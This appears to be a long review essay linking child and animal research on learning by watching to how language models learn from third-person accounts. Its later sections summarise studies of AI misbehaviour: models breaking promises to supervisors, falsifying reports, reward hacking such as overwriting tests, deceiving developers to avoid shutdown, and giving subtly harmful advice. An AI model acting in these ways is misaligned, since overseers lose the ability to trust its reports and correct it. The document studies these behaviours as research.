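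Freezing part of a network is harder to dismiss, because the frozen part belongs to the robot and stays after training ends. But this restraint too lasts only until somebody unfreezes that part. To measure the robot's own resistance, an experimenter would have to remove every such restraint, continue training with the competing reward, and compare the robot with one that had learned to sort equally well without seeing the demonstrations. Even then, a robot that changes slowly might just have a network that is slow to train. It would be better evidence if the robot gave up sorting more slowly than it gave up an arbitrary habit of equal strength.

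### Siding with the grader

Reward training can also give a model an aim that nobody intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for such an aim in four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different points in a single reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Although the study concerns reward training rather than learning by watching, it is relevant here because it comes closer than any of the experiments above to changing a machine's incentives without changing its task.

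A model that follows its developers' intentions and a model that pursues a high score will usually behave alike, since the grader (the program that scores answers during training) mostly rewards what the developers intend. To separate the two, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned, for example, that the grader favoured double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents never showed an AI following either preference, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. If the two copies then wrote different code, the difference showed whether the grader's or the leadership's preference had more influence.

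Across 14 coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with the leadership, the users or a fictional European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three instead, the results changed little over the run, so later versions were probably not just better at absorbing documents. The trend towards the grader was weak or uncertain on some tasks.

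Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

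In the first column, the model also believed the leadership wanted honesty, and in the second, that the leadership wanted the task finished. Switching from the second set of beliefs to the first roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by almost 70. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

The late version kept its promises when it expected honesty to be rewarded, like the child who wipes the table for a sweet, though an observer who saw only its 9% would think it the more honest of the two. The result comes from one training run of one family of models, and the extra training on documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promises much less often than before, perhaps because they made honesty more salient.

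The method also can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. And it can't show that reward training eroded honesty the model had learned from human writing, because the researchers did not trace where the early version's behaviour came from. Testing for that would mean repeating the method at each stage of reward training on a model whose honest behaviour had been shown to come from examples of people being honest.

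## What acting adds to watching

Participants in experiments on watching have usually acted as well as watched. Najar and colleagues made participants copy the demonstrator's choices, and children who saw an adult attack a Bobo doll were soon able to hit one themselves. Many of the children in Rushton's study had already given tokens away once before the test eight weeks later. Some of the apparent lasting effect of watching may therefore have come from acting. Psychologists use the term "rehearsal" for performing an observed behaviour before the test.

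### Giving in company and giving alone

In *Elicitation of Charitable Behavior in Children*, Rosenhan and White (1966) had 120 children, about ten years old, play a miniature bowling game with an adult. The players won gift certificates, and the adult gave half of his or her winnings to charity in front of the child. Each child also played alone. Ten other children played alone without having seen anyone give.

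None of those ten gave anything. Of the 120, 63% gave while the adult was there and 48% gave when alone. Nearly 90% of those who gave alone had also given in front of the adult. In numbers of children, that comes to roughly this:

| | Gave alone | Did not give alone |
|---|---|---|
| Had given in front of the adult | 51 | 25 |
| Had not given in front of the adult | 6 | 38 |

In *Observation and Rehearsal as Determinants of Prosocial Behavior* (1966), Rosenhan and White found that about two-thirds of the children who had rehearsed giving gave again in private, compared with one in seven of those who had not. They suggest that children needed to rehearse as well as watch. Barton (1977), in *The Development, Durability, and Generalizability of Sharing in Preschool Children*, goes further, citing their study as showing that rehearsal strengthens the effect of watching.

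The figures can't show that rehearsal caused the later giving, because the children chose whether to give in front of the adult, and those who did may have been the ones who would have given later anyway. Suppose that rehearsal had no effect, and that 85 of the 120 children were willing to give and 35 were not. A willing child gives nine times out of ten with the adult there, and two times out of three when alone. Then about 76 children give in front of the adult, 57 give alone and 51 do both, which are the numbers in the table.

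The adult's example did matter. None of the ten children who saw no example gave, and the chance of that would be only about one in a thousand if half of all children gave without one. But only six of the 44 children who watched and didn't rehearse gave in private, which is too few to distinguish from none in ten.

### When an adult requires it

An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of rehearsal has to decide who rehearses, because children who choose to rehearse may already be more willing to give. White (1967), in *The Elicitation and Durability of Altruistic Behavior in Children*, compared children who had to practise giving, children who only watched an adult give, and children who watched and could then join in if they wished. If the analysis includes everyone in the last group, even those who never joined in, the children's choice to rehearse can't distort the comparison.

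Children who had only watched did not give significantly more in private than children in the control group. White concluded that watching isn't enough when the behaviour requires giving up something the child cares about. That conclusion is a little strong, since the effect might only have been too small to detect. Still, Rosenhan (1968), in *Some Origins of Concern for Others*, took a similar view of his own experiments, calling the effects of watching quite weak. He thought that a chance to rehearse voluntarily with the adult did more.

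White returned to the question in 1972, with children of the same age. According to Barton, the children who had rehearsed giving once again gave more when alone, whether or not anyone had encouraged them to rehearse. This is some evidence against willingness being the whole explanation, since encouragement should draw in some less willing children. It doesn't settle whether required giving lasts. The longer follow-ups on that question come from classrooms.

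Barton describes an experiment that he ran with a colleague, Osborne, in a kindergarten class of five deaf children. Whenever the teacher saw a child not sharing, the child had to practise sharing in words with a classmate three times. Fifteen weeks after the experiment ended, and after a summer holiday, the children were still sharing toys far more than at the start, even though they had a new teacher, three extra classmates and some new toys. Required practice can therefore be followed by a lasting change, but the experiment had no comparison group, so the children may have shared more simply because they were older.

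In his own experiment, Barton trained 24 preschool children for eight sessions with instructions, demonstrations, practice, prompts and praise, and left eight others untrained for comparison. Some of the 24 practised handing things over, some practised sharing in words, and some practised both. Those who practised only handing things over improved the most during training, even in an art class where nobody was training them, but they lost the whole gain after the training stopped.

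The children who had practised only in words also dropped what they had practised, but they had started handing things over more and were still doing so four weeks later. Barton gives this as a practical reason to train sharing in words. It is also a reason not to assume that repeating an act makes it a child's own. These children's incentives changed too, because the praise ended with the training, and they did not keep up the act that adults had drilled and praised.

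### Skill

In *Toddlers’ action learning and memory from active and observed instructions*, Brezack, Pan and colleagues (2023) found that toddlers learned a skill about as well by watching as by acting. They taught 46 two-year-olds to put together toys such as a cat's face and a snowman. Each child built one toy with coaching and watched a teacher build another, then was tested on both. The toddlers also did equally well with similar toys that nobody had taught them to build.

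The difference appeared a year later, when 26 of the children took a memory test on a video call. They saw a picture of each toy beside a similar one, such as the cat beside a fox, and chose the one they remembered. The odds of choosing correctly were 5.23 times as high for toys they had built as for toys they had watched being built. At that ratio, a child who was right half the time about the watched toys, as he would be by guessing, would be right 84% of the time about the ones he had built.

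Because of the pandemic, Brezack and colleagues could not hand the children the toys again, so they tested whether the children recognised a toy, not whether they could still build it. With 26 children, the size of the advantage is also uncertain. But a benefit that appeared late would not be very surprising. Practice that makes people perform well immediately doesn't always teach them more, and difficulties during practice can help people remember a skill and use it elsewhere (Simon and Bjork, 2002).

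Other work on young children is mixed. Brezack and colleagues cite one experiment in which 16-month-olds learned tool use better by watching than by training with the tool, and another in which 18-month-olds who had practised an action later transferred it better than those who had only watched.

For adults, mentally rehearsing an action they have watched can help more than practising it by hand. In *Role of symbolic coding and rehearsal processes in observational learning*, people remembered a demonstrator's actions best when they turned them into words or numbers and rehearsed these immediately. Physical practice alone did not help. In *The influence of symbolic and motor rehearsal in observational learning*, people watched a film of someone building two constructions. Those who rehearsed mentally built them more accurately, whether or not they also practised by hand. Practising by hand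 made people faster at the simpler construction but did not add to what they had learned from watching.

The difficulty in these tasks was remembering what went where. In sports and similar skills, people also have to produce an unfamiliar movement. In 2006, Derek Ashford and colleagues combined the results of many experiments on such skills, comparing people who practised after seeing demonstrations with people who only practised. Demonstrations improved the form of the movement by about 0.77 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary), but improved the outcome, such as where a ball landed, by only 0.17. Because everyone practised, the comparison measures what watching adds to acting, and we can learn little from it about watching alone.

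### Confidence

Bandura used the term self-efficacy for a person's belief that they can do a particular thing. In 1977 he listed four sources of it: mastery experience (one's own successes), vicarious experience (seeing other people succeed), persuasion, and bodily feelings such as a racing heart. He ranked mastery experience above vicarious experience because people's own successes are the most direct evidence of what they can do, while someone they watched may have been braver or stronger than they are.

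He and his colleagues tested this on adults with a severe fear of snakes. Some watched a therapist handle a boa constrictor, and others handled it themselves, step by step, with the therapist's help. Those who handled the snake became more confident and could do more afterwards than those who only watched, including with a snake of another kind. Their confidence predicted fairly well what each person could do. But handling the snake with help taught them both how to hold it and that nothing terrible happened when they did.

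Watching a skill can make people overconfident that they can perform it. In 2018 Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien reported six experiments with 2,225 people. The more often people watched someone pull a tablecloth from under a set of dishes, the surer they were that they could do it. Repeated watching also led people to expect better results at darts, the moonwalk and an online game, but they did no better than people who had hardly watched. The viewers had learned which steps to take, but not how the steps feel. In the last experiment, people who watched a juggler and then only held the pins gave lower estimates of how much they had learned than people who hadn't touched the pins.

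Someone whose confidence comes from watching a video may start eagerly and give up after the first failure. An observer could mistake this for a lack of commitment when the person had simply overestimated how well they would do.

### The kitten in the basket

Making the movement oneself may be what matters. In the classic experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) kept ten pairs of kittens in the dark for most of their early lives. For three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked round inside a striped drum. Its harness turned a bar that carried the other kitten round in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Later the walkers stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, and they avoided the apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The passengers did neither reliably, although they caught up after a couple of days running about freely.

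Held and Hein concluded that an animal needs to see the changes that its own movements cause. But the kittens carried in a basket may also have been bored and looked at little. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that kittens who could not walk about, but had interesting moving objects to look at, also learned to avoid the drop. Attention may therefore explain some of the effect that Held and Hein attributed to movement. In any case, Held and Hein's kittens were not copying anyone. The experiment is about how an animal learns to steer its body by sight, and has no bearing on whether it adopts another's goal.

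People seem to remember slightly better when they move themselves than when they are moved. Brezack and colleagues cite a study in which adults remembered objects' locations better after reaching for them than after a robot had moved their arm there. Being moved can even be worse for memory than watching. In *Recalling demonstrated and guided movements using imaginary and verbal rehearsal strategies*, people recalled movements better after watching someone demonstrate them than after being guided through them. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the guided group couldn't see the movements.

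Machines differ here, since a robot can learn a lot from a person who pushes its arm through a task. However, the agent Torabi and colleagues built had to move by itself first, like the walking kitten.

### Feedback

If rehearsal does make giving more likely to last, one reason may be that a child who gives gets something back. The other person smiles, or the child feels good, and giving seems more attractive next time. A child who only watches sees what the giver gives up but may not feel that pleasure. Beeler-Duden and Vaish (2024), in *The role of positive emotions in sustaining early prosocial behavior*, start from the puzzle of why anyone helps when it means giving something up with no promise of return, and look to good feelings for part of the answer.

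Adults can supply the feedback too. In one experiment Barton reviews, young children at first kept all their pennies, but began to give some away after an adult prompted and then praised them. In another, neither praise nor hugs alone made girls give away more sweets, but the two together did.

However, feedback can also discourage a behaviour. In *Children’s Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments*, Harbaugh and Krause had children aged 6 to 12 play a game in which each could keep tokens or put them towards something that benefited the whole group. Over repeated rounds, the younger children tended to increase their contributions, while the older ones tended to reduce theirs, as adults do. The older children may have given less because they noticed, as they played, that those who kept their tokens did better.

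Rewards can also discourage the behaviour they follow. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, Warneken and Tomasello gave some toddlers a material reward for helping, praised others and gave the rest nothing. Once the rewards stopped, the rewarded toddlers helped less than the other two groups. If feedback simply made an act more attractive, they should have helped at least as much. It seems that a reward can change a toddler's reason for helping from benefiting the person to getting a toy.

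### Self-perception

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people learn about their own attitudes much as an outsider would. *A Critical Appraisal of Self-Perception Theory* (Sivacek, 1978) summarises his theory as the claim that we have no direct knowledge of our inner states and infer them from what we do and the circumstances in which we do it. A girl who notices she has given away a certificate, though nobody made her, may conclude that she is the kind of person who gives. A girl who only watched has no such evidence about herself, and neither does a girl who gave because an adult insisted, since the adult's insistence explains why she gave.

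Kraut (1973), in *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity*, tried to influence that conclusion directly. Some people who gave to a charity were told they were charitable, and some who refused were told they were uncharitable. When a collector for a second charity asked them later, the labelled donors gave more than unlabelled donors, and the labelled refusers gave less than unlabelled refusers. But the labels came from somebody else, so the labelled donors may have given more in the hope of another compliment.

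Children can also supply the evidence from their own memories. Tasimi and Young (2016) asked 225 children aged six to eight to talk about a time they had been nice, a time they had been mean, or a film they had watched. Those who recalled their own good deeds were more generous afterwards.

Adults respond less consistently. Tasimi and Young note that adults sometimes behave better after thinking of their good deeds and sometimes worse, as if they had earned a rest. Psychologists call the second effect moral licensing. Bem's idea doesn't predict it, because a person who concludes "I am generous" should go on being generous.

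The best-known support for self-perception outside charity has weakened as well. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. About 17% agreed when this was the first request, and 76% agreed when they had earlier agreed to display a tiny sign on the same subject. Later experiments on this "foot-in-the-door" effect seldom found a difference nearly as large. When Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined them in 1983, the average effect was small, and many of the experiments had found no effect.

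Another difficulty for self-perception is that people usually know something about what they want. Someone who has hated olives for years won't conclude that she likes them because she ate one to be polite. Self-perception is more plausible when the attitude is still unformed, which may be why it explains a ten-year-old's first gift to charity better than an adult's twentieth.

### Choosing to act

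If people infer their attitudes from their actions, an action should affect their attitudes more when they chose it. Freedman tested something close to this in 1965. He showed boys of about seven to ten an impressive toy robot and told them not to play with it. He warned some that he would be very angry if they did, and told others only that it was wrong. He then left them alone with the robot, and nearly all obeyed.

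Several weeks later a different adult brought the boys back, supposedly for another purpose, and let them play with whatever they liked. Most of those who had heard the severe threat now played with the robot, but only about a third of those who had heard the mild one did. Freedman had stayed with other boys during the first session, so they had no real temptation to resist, and among them the mild threat did not have this advantage over the severe one. Hearing the mild threat was therefore not enough. The boys seem to have needed to resist the robot on their own, without a threat severe enough to explain why they did.

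Freedman's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's wishes without a good enough reason. A boy who gives up a robot he wants because of a mild remark can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the robot isn't so wonderful, or that playing with it really is wrong. Bem's account predicts the same behaviour without assuming any discomfort.

This is an unusually good test of persistence, since both the person who made the rule and the threat were gone. But the boys were obeying a rule and had not watched anyone else obey it. *The effect of observation of model behavior on the establishment and stability* reports that boys who saw other boys on television resist forbidden toys broke the rule less often than boys who hadn't, both straight afterwards and a week later. Watching alone may not explain the lasting effect, because by the second test these boys had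 already spent one session resisting the toys.

The closest experiment on giving is *Giving Preschoolers Choice Increases Sharing Behavior* (Chernyak and Kushnir, 2013). Three- and four-year-olds had a sticker and met a sad puppet. Some could keep the sticker or give it to the puppet, others could give it or see it thrown away, and the rest had to give it. Most of the children gave. The children then got three more stickers and met another sad character, and those who could have kept the first sticker were the most generous. According to Dewar (2020), children who had to give the first sticker were only half as likely to give away most of their new ones.

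Here the experimenters decided which children had a choice, so willing children did not put themselves in the free group, as they had when Rosenhan and White counted rehearsals. But the second chance came within minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how the children would behave over the following month.

Choice doesn't always matter even at that age. Warneken and Tomasello (2013) gave two-year-olds a chance to help an adult. Some parents were absent, some encouraged their child to help and some ordered their child to help. The children helped about equally in every case, and did so again later with no parent there, even though helping then meant leaving an enjoyable game. Perhaps they already wanted to help and barely noticed the order, whereas few preschoolers already want to give away a sticker.

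Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found in 1999 that the effect of choice also depends on who else might choose. Children in San Francisco worked on word puzzles that they had picked themselves, that an experimenter had picked, or that they believed their mother had picked. Anglo-American children worked hardest on puzzles they had picked themselves, while Asian American children worked hardest on those they believed their mother had picked.

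### From pressure to endorsement

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory has an answer to that result. In their sense, people act autonomously when they endorse what they are doing, whoever suggested it, and a child can fully endorse a mother's choice. The theory arranges the reasons for doing something along a range, from outside pressure to values that the person holds as his or her own. For the boy who wipes the kitchen table, the range might look like this:

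| Name in the theory | Why he wipes the table | When he would probably stop |
|---|---|---|
| External regulation | He gets a sweet, or avoids a scolding | When the sweets and scoldings stop |
| Introjection | He would feel guilty if he didn't | When the guilt wears off, or something eases it |
| Identification | He thinks a clean table matters | When wiping no longer gets it clean |
| Integration | It fits with other things he cares about, such as looking after his family | When it no longer serves them |

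Deci and Ryan use a separate category, intrinsic motivation, for things people do because they enjoy them. A boy who likes the swish of the cloth doesn't need any of these reasons.

Introjection is a problem for the three checks. A child driven by guilt wipes the table when nobody is there, wipes the neighbour's too, and may refuse a sweet offered for leaving it dirty. He passes all three checks, though most people would hesitate to call the aim his own. In a 1994 experiment, Deci and colleagues asked people to do a dull computer task, varied how considerately they asked, and later left people free to continue or stop. Among people asked considerately, those who spent longer on the task tended to report that they valued it and felt free. Among the others, those who spent longer tended to report the opposite. People can therefore keep working on a task when nobody is looking because of pressure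 they internalised during the experiment.

The definition of commitment used here would count both kinds of persistence, as it does a robot's. To tell the two kinds apart, an experimenter would have to ask people how they felt about the task, and people's reports of their own motives are not very reliable. Depending on these reports also weakens the theory. If a choice made for someone can count as autonomous whenever that person endorses it, and the main sign of endorsement is that the person says so, it is hard to imagine a result that would count against the theory.

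Deci and Ryan also expect people to take on the values of those they feel close to. Rosenhan's research on civil rights workers is consistent with this. The fully committed workers had a parent who was devoted to a cause, acted on it and had a warm relationship with them. Those who were only partly committed tended to have a parent who often failed to practise what he or she preached, and the relationship was negative or mixed. Yet when Rosenhan and White gave some children a pleasant time with the adult before the bowling game and others an unpleasant one, it made no difference to what the children gave afterwards. A few minutes with a friendly adult are a poor substitute for years with a warm parent. But activists' children have probably also spent years helping with the cause, so Rosenhan's comparison can't separate the effect of watching from the effect of taking part.

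## Language models trained on accounts of other agents

In pretraining, developers train a language model on a vast collection of web pages, books and computer code written by people. They adjust the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The penalty for errors is the same as in behavioural cloning, but applied to tokens instead of movements. In post-training, developers use example conversations, preferences or rewards to turn the model into an assistant.

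Pretraining resembles watching others because much of the text describes what somebody did. For example, a newspaper might report that a bus driver found a wallet and handed it in. The article is first-person data for writing news, since the model learns to produce the reporter's sentences, but only a third-person demonstration of returning wallets, since the model never has to decide what to do with one. A post-training conversation in which an assistant handles someone else's money is closer to first-person data, because the model will later produce replies in that format.

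### Descriptions that turn into behaviour

To act on the article about the wallet, a model has to use something from its training that the prompt doesn't mention. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, called this out-of-context reasoning, as opposed to learning from examples in the prompt. They trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots and found, to their surprise, that the models could then behave like those chatbots without seeing any of their answers. They also warned that a model trained on text about jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, might use one on the program grading its safety test.

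Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as overwriting the tests that check a program. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether training a model on descriptions of reward hacking could change how often it hacks. They had Claude write two sets of documents about a fictional version of itself, one in which it never hacks and one in which it hacks whenever it can. Both sets used hacking-related words about equally often, and neither contained an example of a hack.

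The largest model hacked on 4.7% of tasks before this training, 9.1% after the first set of documents, about a Claude that hacks, and 3.5% after the second set. A model called Haiku changed in the same way, but one smaller model did not hack more after the first set, and another did not hack less after the second.

Ordinary post-training removed nearly all the increase in the worst behaviour and left small differences in milder behaviours. More of the effect remained after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, as we would expect from Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget less when they learn from their own attempts.

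Language models easily pass the first of the three checks. Training on Hu and colleagues' documents changed the network itself, and the model was tested without the documents. The robot that learned from a single video, by contrast, needed that video at every step.

### Accounts of how AIs behave

Text about AIs may matter more than text about bus drivers, because developers later tell the model that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch to measure the effect. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) each. For some of them, about 1% of the training text was documents about an AI in a difficult position, such as having to design its own successor. Other language models wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots. Each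 document described what the AI chose and why it rejected the alternative. The AI behaved well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two options, one misaligned, such as deceiving the developers to avoid being shut down. The researchers produced thousands of matching documents for each of 2,671 questions and none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned option. The last column gives the rate after the same post-training, with a prompt that called the model helpful, honest and harmless.

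| Text about AIs | Topics with matching documents | Topics without | After post-training, topics with matching documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever was on the web | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad conduct added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good conduct added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

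The model trained on ordinary web text did little better than guessing, which would give 50%. Training on accounts of good conduct cut the rate to 9%. The reduction was just as large on topics without matching documents, so the model had not simply memorised answers.

Accounts of bad conduct seemed to have a much weaker effect when they were spread throughout training, raising the rate only to 51% and making no difference on the other topics. When the researchers used about a tenth as much of this material and put it all at the end, the rate reached 74% and the effect extended to the other topics.

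After post-training, the model whose pretraining had included accounts of bad conduct throughout chose the misaligned option 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. The model trained on accounts of good conduct kept a large advantage, but the post-training was not aimed at this kind of misconduct. OLMo 2, a model of similar size from another team, chose the misaligned option only 8% of the time with the same prompt, without training on any of these documents.

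Tice and colleagues also tried adding kindly AI companions to old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*. This worked much less well than the focused accounts, perhaps because most of a novel is about something else. Anthropic has since had more success with fictional stories of its own.

The effect lasted through further harmless training, and the models' rates stayed about the same after roughly 700 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. But when the researchers trained the models on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, all of them, including the one that had learned from good accounts, began to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

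A two-option test can't show whether a model has adopted an aim. A model could choose the good option just because it had learned that AIs usually behave well in such situations, much as a watcher can know what a demonstrator wants without wanting it too. The model also gave up nothing by choosing the good option.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports testing the same documents on a larger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. At this stage, one copy of the model trained on 230,000 accounts of good conduct, another on the same number of accounts of bad conduct, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and related subjects, with no safety training.

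The copies still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the gaps were smaller. In conversations, the copies trained on good and bad accounts mostly behaved alike and did at least as well as the third copy. The copy trained on bad accounts did best on one measure of concern for people's well-being. In tasks that required the copies to act, including coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three did not differ significantly on average.

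OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the model pay more attention to questions of good conduct, however the AI in them behaved, which would explain why accounts of opposite behaviour had similar effects. Tice and colleagues' result passes the check on setting for new questions of the same kind, but there is little sign that it extends to a model at work. The reinforcement learning didn't reward misconduct, so a conflicting reward can't explain why the effect faded.

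### The same sentences as one's own or someone else's

The accounts in these experiments differed from a model's own replies in content and form. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, kept the sentences the same but changed how they presented them.

The experiment drew on Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a few core beliefs about oneself shape a person's reactions. The researchers used six beliefs, which were that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. For each belief, they trained a separate version of the model on about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus.

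The test described 96 other situations and gave six possible replies to each, one for every belief. The researchers scored a reply of n tokens by its average log probability:

(1/n) Σ log P(token t | everything before it)

The reply with the highest score counted as the model's choice. The training covered only immediate thoughts, so the main results come from five other kinds of question, which the researchers call untrained levels. They included questions about what the person would do, what they would notice and why something had happened.

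The researchers also presented the training sentences to three models in other ways. One version described something that had happened to Sam, then gave the sentence after the words "Sam thought". Another presented the sentence as an entry in the model's own thought record, a kind of diary that therapists ask patients to keep, and a third presented it as an example on a therapy worksheet. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the reply that fitted the trained belief.

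| How the sentences appeared | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Sam's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Worksheet examples | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Before training, each of the six possible replies was chosen 16.7% of the time on average. Llama's rate of choosing the trained belief rose to about 39% after training on its own replies and about 33% after training on reports about Sam. Depending on the model, reports about someone else had 75% to 81% of the effect of the model's own replies.

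The thought record was in the first person, but it had a smaller effect than the reports about Sam in all three models, which is evidence that the word "I" was not responsible for the difference. Wu and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model producing the reaction as its own reply, not on grammatical person. The models had learned to predict the sentences about equally well in all four versions, so poor learning is unlikely to explain the difference.

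Some of the advantage of training on the model's own replies may also come from the match between training and test. The test was a conversation in which the model had to reply to a question about a situation, and its own replies had trained it in the same format. It is therefore too early to compare the result to the benefit that children may get from rehearsal. A test in which the model continued a story about somebody else would help to separate the two explanations.

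It is also doubtful that the models learned anything specifically about themselves. Whichever version a model was trained on, its judgements about itself, Sam and Jordan, who never appeared in the training, changed by similar amounts. Relative to judgements about the self, training on Sam's thoughts changed judgements about Sam only a little more than training on the model's own replies did. Much of the shift was a general tendency to produce such replies. When the researchers subtracted how likely each reply was after the bare request "Say something", the shift in Llama fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief.

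The effect on factual questions is better evidence of a change in behaviour. Wu and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without an extra option, "I don't know". Without it, the models trained to react as if incapable answered about as many questions correctly as those trained to react as if capable. On questions that both groups got right, the "incapable" models were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose "I don't know" when it was offered. That phrase had appeared in only four of their 343 training replies.

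The training had changed whether a model gave answers it could produce, even in a kind of task it had never practised. Wu and colleagues report this for models trained on their own replies, so we can't infer from it whether reading about an incapable Sam would have the same effect. The beliefs also persisted when the researchers dropped the original prompt, which cast the model as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. With a standard assistant prompt or no prompt, the shift in beliefs was 44% to 88% of its original size across ten models.

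Format also seems to matter for serious misconduct. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of activity inside models that could produce emergent misalignment. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated these patterns most strongly, and found many tales of villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make models misbehave more widely, but training on the same content did after a language model had rewritten it as requests and answers.

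That comparison changed both the format and the author, since people had written the documents and a language model had written the answers. Hu et al. and Tice et al. changed models' behaviour with documents that were not in question-and-answer form, but language models had written those too. The phrasing may therefore matter as much as the format. Researchers could test this by having people write the answers.

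### Which characters a model takes after

Rigoli and Lennon expected people to adopt the aims of those who resemble them. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of short stories about humans, reports a similar pattern in language models. When someone told the characters not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. After training on both kinds of character, the assistant was more likely to bring up bees in ordinary conversations. When a prompt told the model to be unhelpful and dismissive, it picked up more from the dismissive characters.

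The researchers also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. For a model trained without those 100 stories, the rate after an insult was about 1%. The test used new subjects and longer conversations, so the behaviour carried over to a setting quite unlike the stories.

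Another experiment came closer to value adoption. In 4,000 stories, a helper gave good advice, but their body language, such as hesitant fingers, suggested that they disliked working on spreadsheets and liked giving emotional support. No helper stated these preferences, turned down a task or chose between the two kinds of work. After training on these stories, the model chose spreadsheet tasks less often when the alternative was giving emotional support.

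However, these stories were only partly third-person data. In the main experiments, each training example was a conversation in which a user asked for a story and the assistant wrote it. The characters were other people, but the text was the assistant's own reply, the format that had the largest effect in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The preference for emotional support also did not conflict with the model's other preferences.

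### When examples or rewards pull the other way

Few experiments have given a model a reason to abandon what it learned from accounts of others. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens as that reason grows stronger. It follows up *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first trained on different documents about how they should behave.

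Baines and colleagues invented a port where AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter under which qualified crews take turns. Another described dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model on one set, then on 8,192 examples in which both rules led to the same choice, and tested it on cases where the rules led to different choices.

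A few direct examples affected a model's behaviour more than a large body of descriptions did. A model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to pick the cheapest crew, the resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The reverse change had a smaller but still large effect, with the model trained on cheapest-crew documents falling from 92% to 46%.

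We couldn't have learned this by asking the models, because the model that followed the charter and the one that had mostly stopped following it knew the charter's rules about equally well and endorsed it about equally often.

Next, the researchers raised the price of the crew that the charter favoured. Without the conflicting examples, the model kept choosing that crew as it became more expensive, but with the examples it gave up the charter much more readily. The price was only a number in the task, and the model earned nothing by saving money, so the first result is weaker evidence of commitment than it seems.

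When Baines and colleagues replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, the charter documents had much less influence. In a model that answered without reasoning first, the documents raised the rate of following the charter by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 after fine-tuning. Both rules earned the same reward in these practice cases, so the reward did not favour choosing the cheaper crew. The CoinRun agents' training had the same ambiguity, and they also learned a goal their trainers hadn't intended. Models that did reason first sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew, and it is unclear whether they had forgotten some of its rules or were ignoring them. Most of these results come from one invented setting and a single training run for each condition.

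A model can also defend a belief under hard questioning even when that belief has little influence on what the model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then expressed this view, defended it in debates and judged its own hacks more favourably. The researchers hoped that if the model learned to hack while believing it was acceptable, it would not generalise to other misconduct.

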